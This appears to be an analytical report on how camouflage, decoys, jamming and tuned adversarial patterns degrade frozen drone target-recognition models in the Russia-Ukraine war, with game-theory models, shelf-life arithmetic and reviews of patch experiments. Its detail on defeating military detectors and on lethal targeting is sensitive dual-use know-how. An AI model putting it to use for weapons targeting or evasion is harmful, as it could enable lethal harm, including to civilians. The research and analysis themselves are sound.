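# How Adversary Countermeasures Age Fixed Target-Recognition Models, and How Fast Updates Can Be Tested

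## How onboard target recognition works and what it means to freeze it

Automatic target recognition is software that searches the output of a camera or another sensor for objects of military interest and sorts them into classes such as "tank" or "truck". Armed forces have pursued it for decades, and the war between Russia and Ukraine has made it cheaper. A neural network that recognises vehicles now runs on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars or less and fits in an expendable drone.

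Such a network consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program adjusts them over many labelled example images until the network's outputs match the labels. Engineers then copy the trained network onto the drone. It is called a frozen model because its parameters stay the same until someone installs a new version. Meanwhile, the opponent can keep changing things, for example by repainting a truck overnight. A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a sensor, a model or a radio link fail. Two intervals determine how useful the software remains. Its shelf life runs from installation until countermeasures have removed a stated share of its usefulness. The update lag runs from the first appearance of a countermeasure to the installation of a model that works despite it.

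### From camera frame to decision

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, divides target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. A program called a detector usually handles detection and classification together. One free example is YOLOv8, which the Kyiv Independent mentions in *AI drones in Ukraine* when describing how heavily Ukrainian developers rely on open-source software. The name YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", refers to how the network processes the whole image in a single pass. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

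The score reflects how closely a patch of the image matches the patterns the model learned to associate with a class. It looks like a probability, but it isn't guaranteed to equal the chance that the label is correct. When an image is unlike the training images, which engineers call out of distribution, the score can be far too low or too high. For example, a real truck may score near zero, and a heap of scrap may score 0.9.

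The software then applies a confidence threshold, the score above which it acts on a detection or shows it to the operator. Suppose a frame yields a tank at 0.83, a truck at 0.56 and a farm shed that the detector labels "truck" at 0.48. With the threshold at 0.5, the software keeps the tank and the truck and correctly discards the shed. At 0.4 the shed would become a false alarm, and at 0.6 the truck would be missed. As long as the scores of real vehicles overlap with those of sheds and haystacks, no threshold eliminates both errors, so whoever sets it has to choose between more false alarms and more missed targets.

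Tracking links the detections in one frame to those in the next, so that the software treats a moving rectangle as one vehicle. It also helps filter out false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a detector that produces one false alarm per thousand frames would raise one about every 33 seconds, so designers commonly require a detection to persist over several frames before the system acts on it.

The last step in the chain is the decision to attack, made by a person or by a rule. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for interceptor drones, which hunt the long-range Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the module finds the Shahed in a thermal image and draws a green contour around it, while the pilot still flies by hand and decides when to attack. In a self-targeting drone, the same contour would go to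 a program that steers toward any object with the right class and a high enough score.

There are few performance figures for these systems, and most come from people with something to sell. The Fourth Law claims about 80% recognition accuracy for the interceptor module, but that figure doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in 2025 that Avengers, a system that analyses drone video on the ground, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* This means it missed about 30%, and the figure doesn't cover false alarms.

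Range estimates differ even more. Based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, CSIS puts recognition at 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. A manufacturer cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies by video feed, cannot recognise targets at 500 metres. Cameras probably explain much of the gap. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's accumulated footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said that software trained on it can tell a tank from a human, but that the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

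### Lock-on guidance, where the pilot does the recognising

Much of what manufacturers and ministries call AI targeting skips most of this chain. In lock-on guidance, a human operator finds and selects an object on the screen, and the software follows it. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module works this way, taking over for roughly the last 500 metres of flight to steer an FPV drone into the selected target. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, sells a comparable system called Underdog, which completes the mission after an operator designates the target, as Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes in *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*.

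CSIS staff watched The Fourth Law demonstrate its product. The pilot spotted a moving truck in a zoomed-in section of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

By contrast, the ZIR kit, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, performs automatic target recognition. Its maker trained it on open-source data to find infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, and it locks onto them from about 1 km.

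Paint can disrupt a detector more easily than a simple lock-on tracker. The tracker stores the appearance of the selected patch and searches for the same patch in the next frame, without needing to identify it as a truck. If a crew has painted the truck in stripes, as some crews in this war have, the stripes are part of the stored patch, and a bold pattern may even make it easier to follow. The pilot, who recognised the truck in the first place, can also use wheel tracks, movement and common sense. A detector has only its parameters to recognise the truck with. If the new paint makes the truck look unlike those in the training images, the score can fall below the threshold. The detector then draws no rectangle, so no track starts and the rest of the chain has nothing to work on.

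Lock-on trackers fail when the target's appearance changes after selection. The Institute for the Study of War describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment into a pile of debris. Shadows and tree cover cause similar trouble. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in his software was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadow, whereas older software followed a set of pixels. He did not mention a drawback, which is that a tracker should share more of the detector's weakness to unfamiliar paint the more it relies on learned knowledge of what vehicles look like.

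### What stays fixed, and how it changes

Freezing a model fixes its parameters, its class list and its threshold. The parameters determine which patterns raise a score. The class list determines what the detector can report. A model with no class for a new kind of ground robot will either miss the robot or label it as the nearest class it has. The threshold determines how high a score must be to count as a detection. Engineers can change the threshold without retraining, but lowering it to detect repainted trucks also makes the detector mistake more sheds for trucks. Some quantities do change during flight, such as the tracker's estimate of where the truck is and its stored picture of the patch, but they are lost with the drone and don't change the parameters.

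CSIS describes the AI on Ukrainian drones as limited, for now, to basic object recognition and tracking, and says that engineers retrain the models on fresh operational data. This retraining appears to be what CSIS means when it writes that machine learning lets drones learn from each operation and refine their responses over time. The Institute for the Study of War also lists modifying and training the model for new environments among the jobs that remain with humans.

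There are good reasons not to have small drones learn on their own. Training takes far more memory and computation than running a finished model, and Underdog runs on computers as limited as the Raspberry Pi Zero 2, a hobbyist board. Learning also requires correct answers. A detector that misses a camouflaged truck gets no signal that it made an error, and a drone that explodes on impact returns no data. Even if a drone could learn, its software would no longer match the version its makers tested.

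Developers keep the models small so that they can retrain them quickly. According to CSIS, the new training images come from the developers' own battlefield operations, social media, and defence ministry data that they may use inside a protected environment. Installing a retrained model means replacing the parameter file on the drone's computer, and often the code around it. A technician can do this over a cable or with a memory card, or the computer can download the file if it has a network connection.

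Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, is easier to update than attack drones are. CSIS reports that its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new threat and then upgrades all the stations remotely. Attack drones are harder to update because many are stored in crates with scattered units, and because Ukraine flew some 400 drone types in a single month of 2025. Information on how often their makers update them has to come from the makers' own accounts.

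An opponent can also capture an installed model. Ukrainian officials told the *New York Times* that a computer recovered from a Russian drone was unencrypted, and that its code revealed which kinds of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). An opponent with a working copy of a frozen model can take its time testing disguises on it. CSIS notes that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, mainly to stop Russia from copying it.

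### Four countermeasures and where they strike

Camouflage, such as paint, nets or foliage, changes the appearance of a real target so that its score drops and the model misses it. A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable tank, that scores high and causes a false alarm. Both change the image that the frozen parameters score, and retraining the model can counter either one. CSIS gives a mixed assessment of how well current software copes. In its summary, it credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but its list of unsolved problems begins with decoys and camouflage that confuse both algorithms and operators.

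Jamming and spoofing interfere with radio signals and do not change what a truck looks like to the drone's camera. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, whether the signal is the pilot's control link or satellite navigation. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, typically an imitation of a navigation satellite that gives the drone a wrong position. A spoofed drone may therefore fly to the wrong place even if its detector works perfectly. The remedy is often outside the recognition model too. When jamming began to defeat the DJI Mavic, a commercial quadcopter, its operators received new firmware that let them change radio frequencies, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*.

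Jamming matters here mainly because it cuts the pilot off from the drone. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable object within 200 to 300 metres, which is why a module that takes over at 500 metres is worth buying. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 km away without AI-assisted guidance. But pilots can only lock onto what they can see. If jamming cuts the video before the target comes into view, the drone needs a cable, a fixed set of coordinates or the ability to recognise targets for itself.

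### How widely armies use it

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian developer who still called machine vision "raw" after almost two years of testing. It also noted that both armies had turned to drones steered through fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, only about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

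In September 2025, Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would carry terminal guidance within six to nine months. Five months later, a representative of SkyFall, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, told Ukrainska Pravda that machine vision was "hardly being used at all" by the military (*Vampire bomber drones to be entirely produced in Ukraine by year's end*, 2026). The representative was answering a question about automatic tracking on SkyFall's own Shrike drone, so the statement covers lock-on guidance as well as recognition. It is more credible because SkyFall wants to sell the technology and had reason to describe it as popular.

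Other accounts are more optimistic. The Kyiv Independent calls last-mile lock-on "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, and more than 30 Ukrainian formations use TFL-1. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, and sets a goal of equipping every frontline drone. These figures are counts of products, companies and units. A formation can own TFL-1 and fly most of its missions without it, so SkyFall and the ministry could both be right. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the technology reaches units unevenly and quotes a Ukrainian serviceman who had seen no widespread practical use of such systems.

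Reports from the second half of 2026 describe newer capabilities but do not establish what share of drones have them. Meduza's digest of the *NYT* investigation (2026) states that machine vision had so far been used at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. In October a speaker quoted by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda described AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the pilot may not see it at all. This is automatic target recognition used to help a human pilot. As of late 2026, it seems that lock-on guidance is common but patchy, recognition software helps some pilots find targets, and drones that choose their own targets remain experimental.

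### Whether a human authorises every strike

Ukraine's defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, although the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Meduza wrote in July 2026 that every drone so far had needed at least one human operator. An interceptor that shot down a Shahed over Kharkiv region that year automated 95% of the engagement but still required one click from the operator, according to Euromaidan Press's *One click from operator* (2026).

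Several reports contradict this, but the quality of their evidence varies widely. The weakest evidence comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that ten quadcopters with no radio link killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence for it. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, was better placed to know and had little reason to invent an exception to his own ministry's rule. He said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that a drone which chooses targets with no link to a pilot had been through trial strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not gone into mass production.

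The Russian case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones used in these attacks had Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside and no antenna for an operator's signal. *New York Times* reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. The missing antenna rules out a pilot at the moment of impact, but it doesn't prove that the drone picked its own target, since a drone can also fly to a preset point by comparing the ground with stored images. The evidence that it picked its own target comes from Ukrainian experts, who say the code shows that the makers had trained the drone to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

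Part of the disagreement is over what counts as authorisation. Somebody in Russia chose that petrol station but, according to the Ukrainian account, the software chose the tank. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, a decoy that fools the detector will often fool the operator too. Without an operator, there is nobody to stop a false alarm.

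## Theory: why a fixed model loses value when the opponent can adapt

Any recognition model gets worse as scenes come to differ from its training images, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Snow falls, the front moves from steppe into forest, or an army brings in a new type of truck. Engineers call this drift. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of update policies that includes models left frozen between updates, simulates an abrupt switch, a gradual transition and a pair of conditions that keep alternating, as seasons do. All of these changes happen regardless of the model's parameters. Snow hides some trucks, but it also makes dark ones stand out.

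A crew that repaints its trucks can keep only the patterns that fool the detector. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback, separates outside shifts, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by using the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the second kind performative drift and notes that both can affect a system at once. Camouflage designed to beat a particular detector is a hostile case of performative drift.

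Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured both effects on the same detector. They studied Twitter accounts run by state-backed influence campaigns, so the numbers don't carry over to trucks, but the comparison is useful. They trained the detector on 12 campaigns that Twitter had already taken down and graded it with the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 on their balanced tests. The detector scored 0.90 on familiar campaigns and 0.76 on later campaigns by the same states. It scored 0.28, worse than guessing, against simulated accounts that had practised evading another frozen detector by trial and error.

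Ordinary drift can also seriously degrade a fixed model. The same detector scored only 0.50 on later campaigns by states it had never seen, none of which were responding to it. Adaptation hurts a detector only when the opponent is trying to evade detection. When the simulated accounts learned to seek attention instead, they began retweeting quickly and emotionally, and a frozen detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Similarly, a crew that paints large markings on its trucks so that its own side won't shoot at them may make the trucks easier to detect.

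### The advantage of moving second

A developer who installs a frozen model moves first in what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other then responds. Let R(m, c) be the share of vehicles that model m recognises when the opponent uses countermeasure c, and count "do nothing" as one of the countermeasures. Once m is fixed, a fully informed opponent can pick whichever c makes R(m, c) smallest. Because doing nothing is always an option, this minimum can never exceed R(m, nothing), and it is lower if any countermeasure works. Snow, by contrast, could raise or lower recognition, because nobody chooses it to defeat the model. The developer's best option is to choose, before the opponent responds, the model with the highest worst-case recognition.

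Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) were the first to turn this into a systematic method, in *Adversarial Classification*. They pointed out that software built to follow ordinary drift does not solve the problem, because it accounts for changes in the data over time but not for changes made in response to the classifier. In their game, the adversary incurs a penalty for each feature of a message it changes. It finds the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if that total is less than its gain from getting through.

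They tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. A standard filter, which adds up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of the spam emails. They then simulated a spammer who knew every parameter of the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message, and all 481 spam emails got through. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, 408 got through.

However, a developer who foresees the response can recover much of the loss. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter to detect innocent-looking messages that were probably disguised spam. It missed 93 of the emails with added words, about as many as the standard filter had missed before the spammer adapted, and 164 of those with synonyms. The method assumes that the developer knows the opponent's costs and strategy, which is hard when the opponent is an army.

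Tian and Rizoiu show that a frozen detector can be much harder to evade without such exact knowledge. They trained a detector against simulated accounts, from the easiest to the hardest to catch. It missed 15% of adaptive accounts, while a detector trained only on past campaigns missed 43% and raised slightly more false alarms. When they froze the first detector and trained new accounts to evade it, it missed only 18% to 23% of them. But the new accounts could vary only the emotion, type and timing of their posts, which the training had also varied. Truck crews can do things that nobody put into the simulation, such as hanging a net or welding on a cage.

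Repeated adaptation by both sides does not necessarily lead to a stable outcome. In the spam experiment, the spammer padded messages with innocent words, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them until the filter no longer associated them with spam, and then used them again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Similarly, an old paint scheme may become effective again if developers drop it from the training images because nobody uses it any more. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a simulated contest between an eavesdropper and a defender who adjusts an alarm threshold. Neither side settled on a fixed strategy, and whichever had adapted last held the advantage for that round.

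Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. Freezing a model therefore doesn't always make its developer the first mover. If a company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their emails once a week, the spammers effectively move first, because the filter that matters to them is the one retrained in response to their emails. Similarly, a developer who could install a new model within two days would be the second mover against a brigade that needs two months to repaint its vehicles.

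*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes two earlier versions of the game. Brückner and Scheffer studied it in 2011 with the learner moving first, and Brückner and others studied it in 2012 with both sides moving at once. A developer can also avoid committing to a single model. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), each side draws its strategy at random. For drones, this would mean testing several models and loading different ones onto different aircraft, so that a pattern tuned to one model might fail against another.

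### An illustrative shelf-life calculation

How much value the second mover takes away depends on how long each advantage lasts. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a detector recognises 0.8 of enemy vehicles before a countermeasure and 0.3 after it. A new countermeasure appears every T days, and the update lag is L days, with L no greater than T. In each cycle the detector spends L days at 0.3 and T − L days at 0.8, so its average is

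(0.3 × L + 0.8 × (T − L)) / T = 0.8 − 0.5 × L/T.

The shelf life of each installed model is the T − L days between its installation and the next countermeasure. With a new countermeasure every 56 days, the results are:

| Update lag (days) | Shelf life (days) | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49 | 0.74 |
| 28 | 28 | 0.55 |
| 56 | 0 | 0.30 |

Only the ratio of L to T affects the average. A developer who cuts the lag from 28 days to 14 gains nothing if the opponent starts producing countermeasures every 28 days instead of every 56. If L is longer than T, the formula no longer applies, because each update arrives after the next countermeasure is already in use, and recognition stays at 0.3.

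The formula assumes that every enemy crew adopts the countermeasure on the day it appears. In practice, paint spreads from unit to unit. If a share a of the vehicles carries it, recognition is 0.8 − 0.5 × a. Suppose adoption rises steadily from zero to all vehicles over 28 days. With a 28-day lag, the average is then about 0.68 instead of 0.55. With a 7-day lag it is 0.79, because the update arrives when only a quarter of the vehicles have the new paint. Shelf life now depends on how much loss is acceptable. If the limit is a loss of a quarter of the original 0.8, the model reaches it about 11 days after the first painted truck appears. Slow adoption also gives developers fewer painted trucks to photograph, so they may need longer to retrain.

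The formula also assumes that each update restores recognition to 0.8. If it restores only 0.7, the average becomes 0.7 − 0.4 × L/T, or 0.65 with a 7-day lag. An update can also weaken recognition of earlier countermeasures. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that face new attacks one after another. Its definition of success allows a larger error during a "grace period" after each new attack, much like the update lag, and then requires the model to cope with every attack known so far. In its experiments, simply training further on the newest attack made the classifier weaker against earlier ones. An opponent can exploit this by returning to an earlier paint scheme. The paper's remedy adds a training penalty when altering an image moves the model's outputs far from those for the original.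 This reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that countermeasures arrive on a fixed schedule. An opponent responding to the model may start on the next countermeasure only when a new version defeats the old paint. If finding it then takes K days, a full cycle lasts L + K days and the average is 0.8 − 0.5 × L/(L + K). With K at 28 days, a 28-day lag still gives 0.55, but a 7-day lag gives 0.70 instead of 0.74. Faster updates still help, but less, because they also prompt the opponent to act sooner.

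At the other extreme, both sides may act on their own timetables without watching each other. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a paper on computer intrusions, builds on a game like this, in which two players take a shared resource back from each other at regular intervals. A player who moves half as often as the opponent moves in half of the opponent's intervals, on average halfway through, and so holds the resource a quarter of the time. A developer who updated every 112 days against a new countermeasure every 56 days would be in that position. Even if each update dealt with every countermeasure seen so far, recognition would average about 0.43.

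### Why decoys need no paint

Decoys reduce a detector's value even if it still recognises real vehicles as well as before. Suppose there are three decoys for every real vehicle, and the detector recognises 80% of real vehicles but mistakes 60% of decoys for real ones. For each real vehicle, there are 0.8 real detections and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 false ones. Only 0.8 out of 2.6 detections, or about 31%, are real, so a drone that attacked every detection would hit decoys more than two thirds of the time.

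Improving the detector has limited benefit. If it mistook only 20% of decoys for targets, 57% of its detections would be real. For 80% to be real, it could mistake no more than about 7% of decoys for targets. The opponent can cancel such improvements by setting out more decoys, without knowing how the model works.

A frozen detector may also be unable to recognise that a decoy is new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier to separate known classes gives it no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A model trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that its internal features distinguished dogs from those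 classes barely better than chance.

More capable networks do not reliably solve this problem. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that methods based on a single threshold often accept unknown objects that resemble a known class, and that more capable networks can make this worse. A good decoy is such an object. Developers can photograph a decoy and add it to the training images as a separate class. This protects the next version of the model, but only against decoys that look like the one photographed, and it does not protect drones already in the field.

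### The threshold dilemma

The next table also uses invented numbers. It shows how lowering the confidence threshold to catch painted trucks might change the model's detections in an area with 10 plain military trucks, 10 painted ones, 30 decoys and 40 civilian vehicles.

| Objects accepted | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain military trucks (of 10) | 8 | 9 |
| Painted military trucks (of 10) | 3 | 7 |
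| Decoys (of 30) | 18 | 24 |
| Civilian vehicles (of 40) | 2 | 8 |

Lowering the threshold recovers four painted trucks and one plain one, but it also marks six more decoys and six more civilian vehicles as targets. The share of detections that are real falls only from 35% to 33%, so a developer watching only that figure could easily miss that the number of civilian vehicles marked has quadrupled.

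Retraining can move these scores apart, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some conflict. A painted truck is a known object with a changed appearance, and the model should accept it. A decoy is an unknown object, and the model should reject it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call the tension between these aims the "sensitive-robust dilemma". For classifiers that judge an input by their highest class score, they proved that

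E ≥ C − √(2 × (R − log K)) − 2d.

Here E is the classifier's error on known objects whose appearance has changed, K is the number of classes, and R measures the classifier's overconfidence on unknown objects. d is a distance between the images of changed known objects and the images of unknown objects, and C is a constant set by the model type and the data. Training the classifier to be less sure of unknown objects lowers R, which raises the minimum possible error on changed known objects. The effect is strongest when d is small, meaning that the two groups look alike to the model, which is what decoy makers are trying to achieve.

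The theorem applies to a particular family of methods, and Zhang and colleagues present a method that they say avoids the conflict. It uses separate measures of uncertainty for unknown objects and for changed ones. On standard image collections, it rejected unknown objects as well as the best existing methods without losing accuracy on changed images, whereas some of those methods lost around 15% when the images contained slight noise. So the conflict is not inevitable. But nobody designed the images in those collections to defeat the new method, and a decoy maker with a captured drone could design decoys to do so.

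Training a model to ignore paint has its own risk. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines handwritten-digit classifiers trained to ignore small changes. Attackers could alter an image to show a different digit without changing the classifier's answer, and this could reduce its true accuracy to that of random guessing. A detector trained to ignore unusual colours and outlines might similarly ignore the details that distinguish an army truck from a farmer's.

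Sometimes a model should reject even a real target. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that some changes in appearance leave too little to classify, and that researchers have not agreed which changes a model should tolerate and which it should reject. A truck entirely covered by a net may be one such case, because a model that recognised it would also accept many other net-covered heaps as trucks.

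### Costs, ignorance and other sensors

Countermeasures always cost something, which reduces the second mover's advantage. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) separates an attacker's initial costs from ongoing ones that grow with use. Finding a pattern that works is an initial cost, and painting each truck is an ongoing one. Some countermeasures also interfere with the vehicle's job. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer won't disguise an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Similarly, a crew won't hang so much netting on a truck that it can't drive.

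A shorter update lag can put an opponent off looking for countermeasures at all. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model an attacker who decides how hard to search for a weakness after seeing how well the defender is prepared. The attacker gives up searching when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c,

where m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses first, and μ is the rate at which the defender repairs those the attacker has exploited. On the other side, v is the value to the attacker of each day a weakness lasts, r is how productive the search is, and c is what it costs. For a drone developer, cutting the update lag raises μ. A pattern that takes a month to find and stops working after three days may not be worth the paint. The shelf-life formula leaves this effect out and so may understate the value of fast updates.

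Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender will eventually cover them all, provided that each attack has a lasting chance of being discovered, repairs work and later updates preserve those repairs. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender can eventually cover any particular one but may never have all of them covered at once. How quickly the defender covers attacks depends heavily on how well repairs generalise. Suppose there are 20 effective paint patterns and the developer meets one at random in each round. If each update deals with only the pattern just seen, their method gives an average of about 72 rounds to cover them all. If the patterns fall into four equal families and each update deals with a whole family, the average is about eight rounds.

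The opponent may also not know what works. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's parameters. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls that unrealistic in security settings, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, study attackers who must learn about a classifier themselves. A spammer can send a thousand test messages and see which get through, but a truck crew never sees the confidence score. If a drone flies past, the crew can't tell whether the cause was the paint, the pilot or a dead battery.

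Secrecy gives less protection than it seems, though, because an opponent without a captured model can practise on a similar one, such as a free open-source detector. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, the most damaging accounts had first practised on a stand-in detector that the researchers did not use in the final tests.

A second source of information can help if the countermeasure doesn't affect it. Tian and Rizoiu also tested published detectors against the same accounts. The four that classified each account separately scored between 0.21 and 0.39. Two that also used links between accounts scored about 0.60, probably because changing one account's posts disturbs those links less. In a drone, a thermal camera could help in the same way, since paint chosen for its colour may do little to hide a hot engine.

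The gain from using more than one sensor depends on how the software combines them. Suppose paint has cut the ordinary camera's recognition of real vehicles to 30%, while a thermal camera still finds 70%. The ordinary camera accepts 60% of decoys, and the thermal camera accepts only 10% because most decoys are cold. If their errors are independent and either camera can trigger a detection, the drone finds 79% of real vehicles but also accepts 64% of decoys. With three decoys per vehicle, only 29% of its detections are real. If both cameras have to agree, 54% of detections are real, but the drone finds just 21% of the vehicles.

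Opponents can also adapt to the second sensor, for example by putting a heater in the decoy. Radar recognition software has a similar problem with "confusers", objects that it mistakes for targets. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) reviews several attempts to make the software reject them.

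## Controlled experiments: camouflage patterns tested against aerial detectors

An adversarial pattern is a surface design that a computer program has tuned to make a recognition model fail. A second mover with access to the model would choose this kind of pattern. Ordinary camouflage is meant to make a truck blend into its surroundings when a person looks at it. Nobody has tuned unfamiliar paint schemes, such as the stripes on some trucks in Ukraine, against a model. They may lower the detector's score because the training images contain nothing like them, or they may have no effect.

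These effects are easy to confuse in an experiment. A printed sheet on a car's roof hides part of the car, so the detector's score may drop even if the pattern on the sheet does nothing. To measure what the tuning adds, experimenters also need to test a plain or random pattern of the same size in the same place, but not every study reports such a control.

Most of the studies measure average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms across all confidence thresholds. The common version, AP50, counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles is at least half of the total area they cover. A stricter version averages AP over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. An AP of 0.28 does not mean the detector finds 28% of the vehicles, so these scores can't directly replace the recognition rates in the shelf-life formula.

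### Patches and decals seen from above

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports the fullest test on real cars, though it is now dated. Researchers put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from above, in sun and shade, parked and moving. The footage, including shots of the cars without patches, came to 7,351 frames. With a patch on the roof, the average confidence of a YOLOv3 detector fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual level, depending on the car and the light. The researchers did not film a control patch, so part of that fall may come from covering the roof rather than from the pattern.

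Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, returned to this design with the same type of detector. They pasted patches into aerial images of a street. The detector's AP was 0.56 without patches, 0.20 with a random pattern on each roof, and 0.06 with a tuned patch there instead. The random pattern alone thus produced 0.36 of the 0.50 drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the tuning, but their confidence scores support this better than their AP does, since confidence fell by 73% with the tuned patch and by 29% with the random one. The paper's physical results come from the 2021 experiment, which the caption of the results table cites, and the scores and frame counts are identical.

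Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran a more demanding test of printable designs in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They measured which colours their printer could reproduce and limited one of their designs to those colours. They then placed two-metre decals on a box truck and two pickups in a simulated city, and tested 11 models on 2,534 views from heights of 19 to 63 metres. Four were detectors, and the other seven were segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing rectangles.

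With the tuned decal, the detectors missed between 3% and 7% of the vehicles they had found without a decal. With an untuned decal of the same size they missed between 1% and 5%, and tuning added at most 2.6 percentage points for any detector. These decals would therefore have given vehicles little protection from a drone that relies on a detector. Some segmentation models did much worse, including DeepLabv3, which failed on 77% of the vehicles with the printable tuned decal and 17% with the untuned one.

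### Patterns that cover the whole target

Paint can cover far more of a vehicle than a decal. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed a whole-car pattern meant to keep working as the light, weather and viewing angle changed. They tested it on 4,320 simulated images, taken from 5 to 20 metres away in six kinds of light and weather. The average AP50 of six detectors fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and the starting score of 0.61 suggests that they already had difficulty detecting the simulated car.

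Lou and colleagues also printed the pattern on stickers, covered a 1:24 scale toy car with them, and took about 1,200 photographs. The pattern reduced YOLOv3's AP50 from 0.91 to 0.28. It was less effective in low light, where AP50 was 0.36, than in normal light, where it was 0.18. Lighting made a much larger difference for GCAC, a rival design from 2025, with an AP50 of 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light. A vehicle with the GCAC pattern might therefore lose most of its concealment at dusk.

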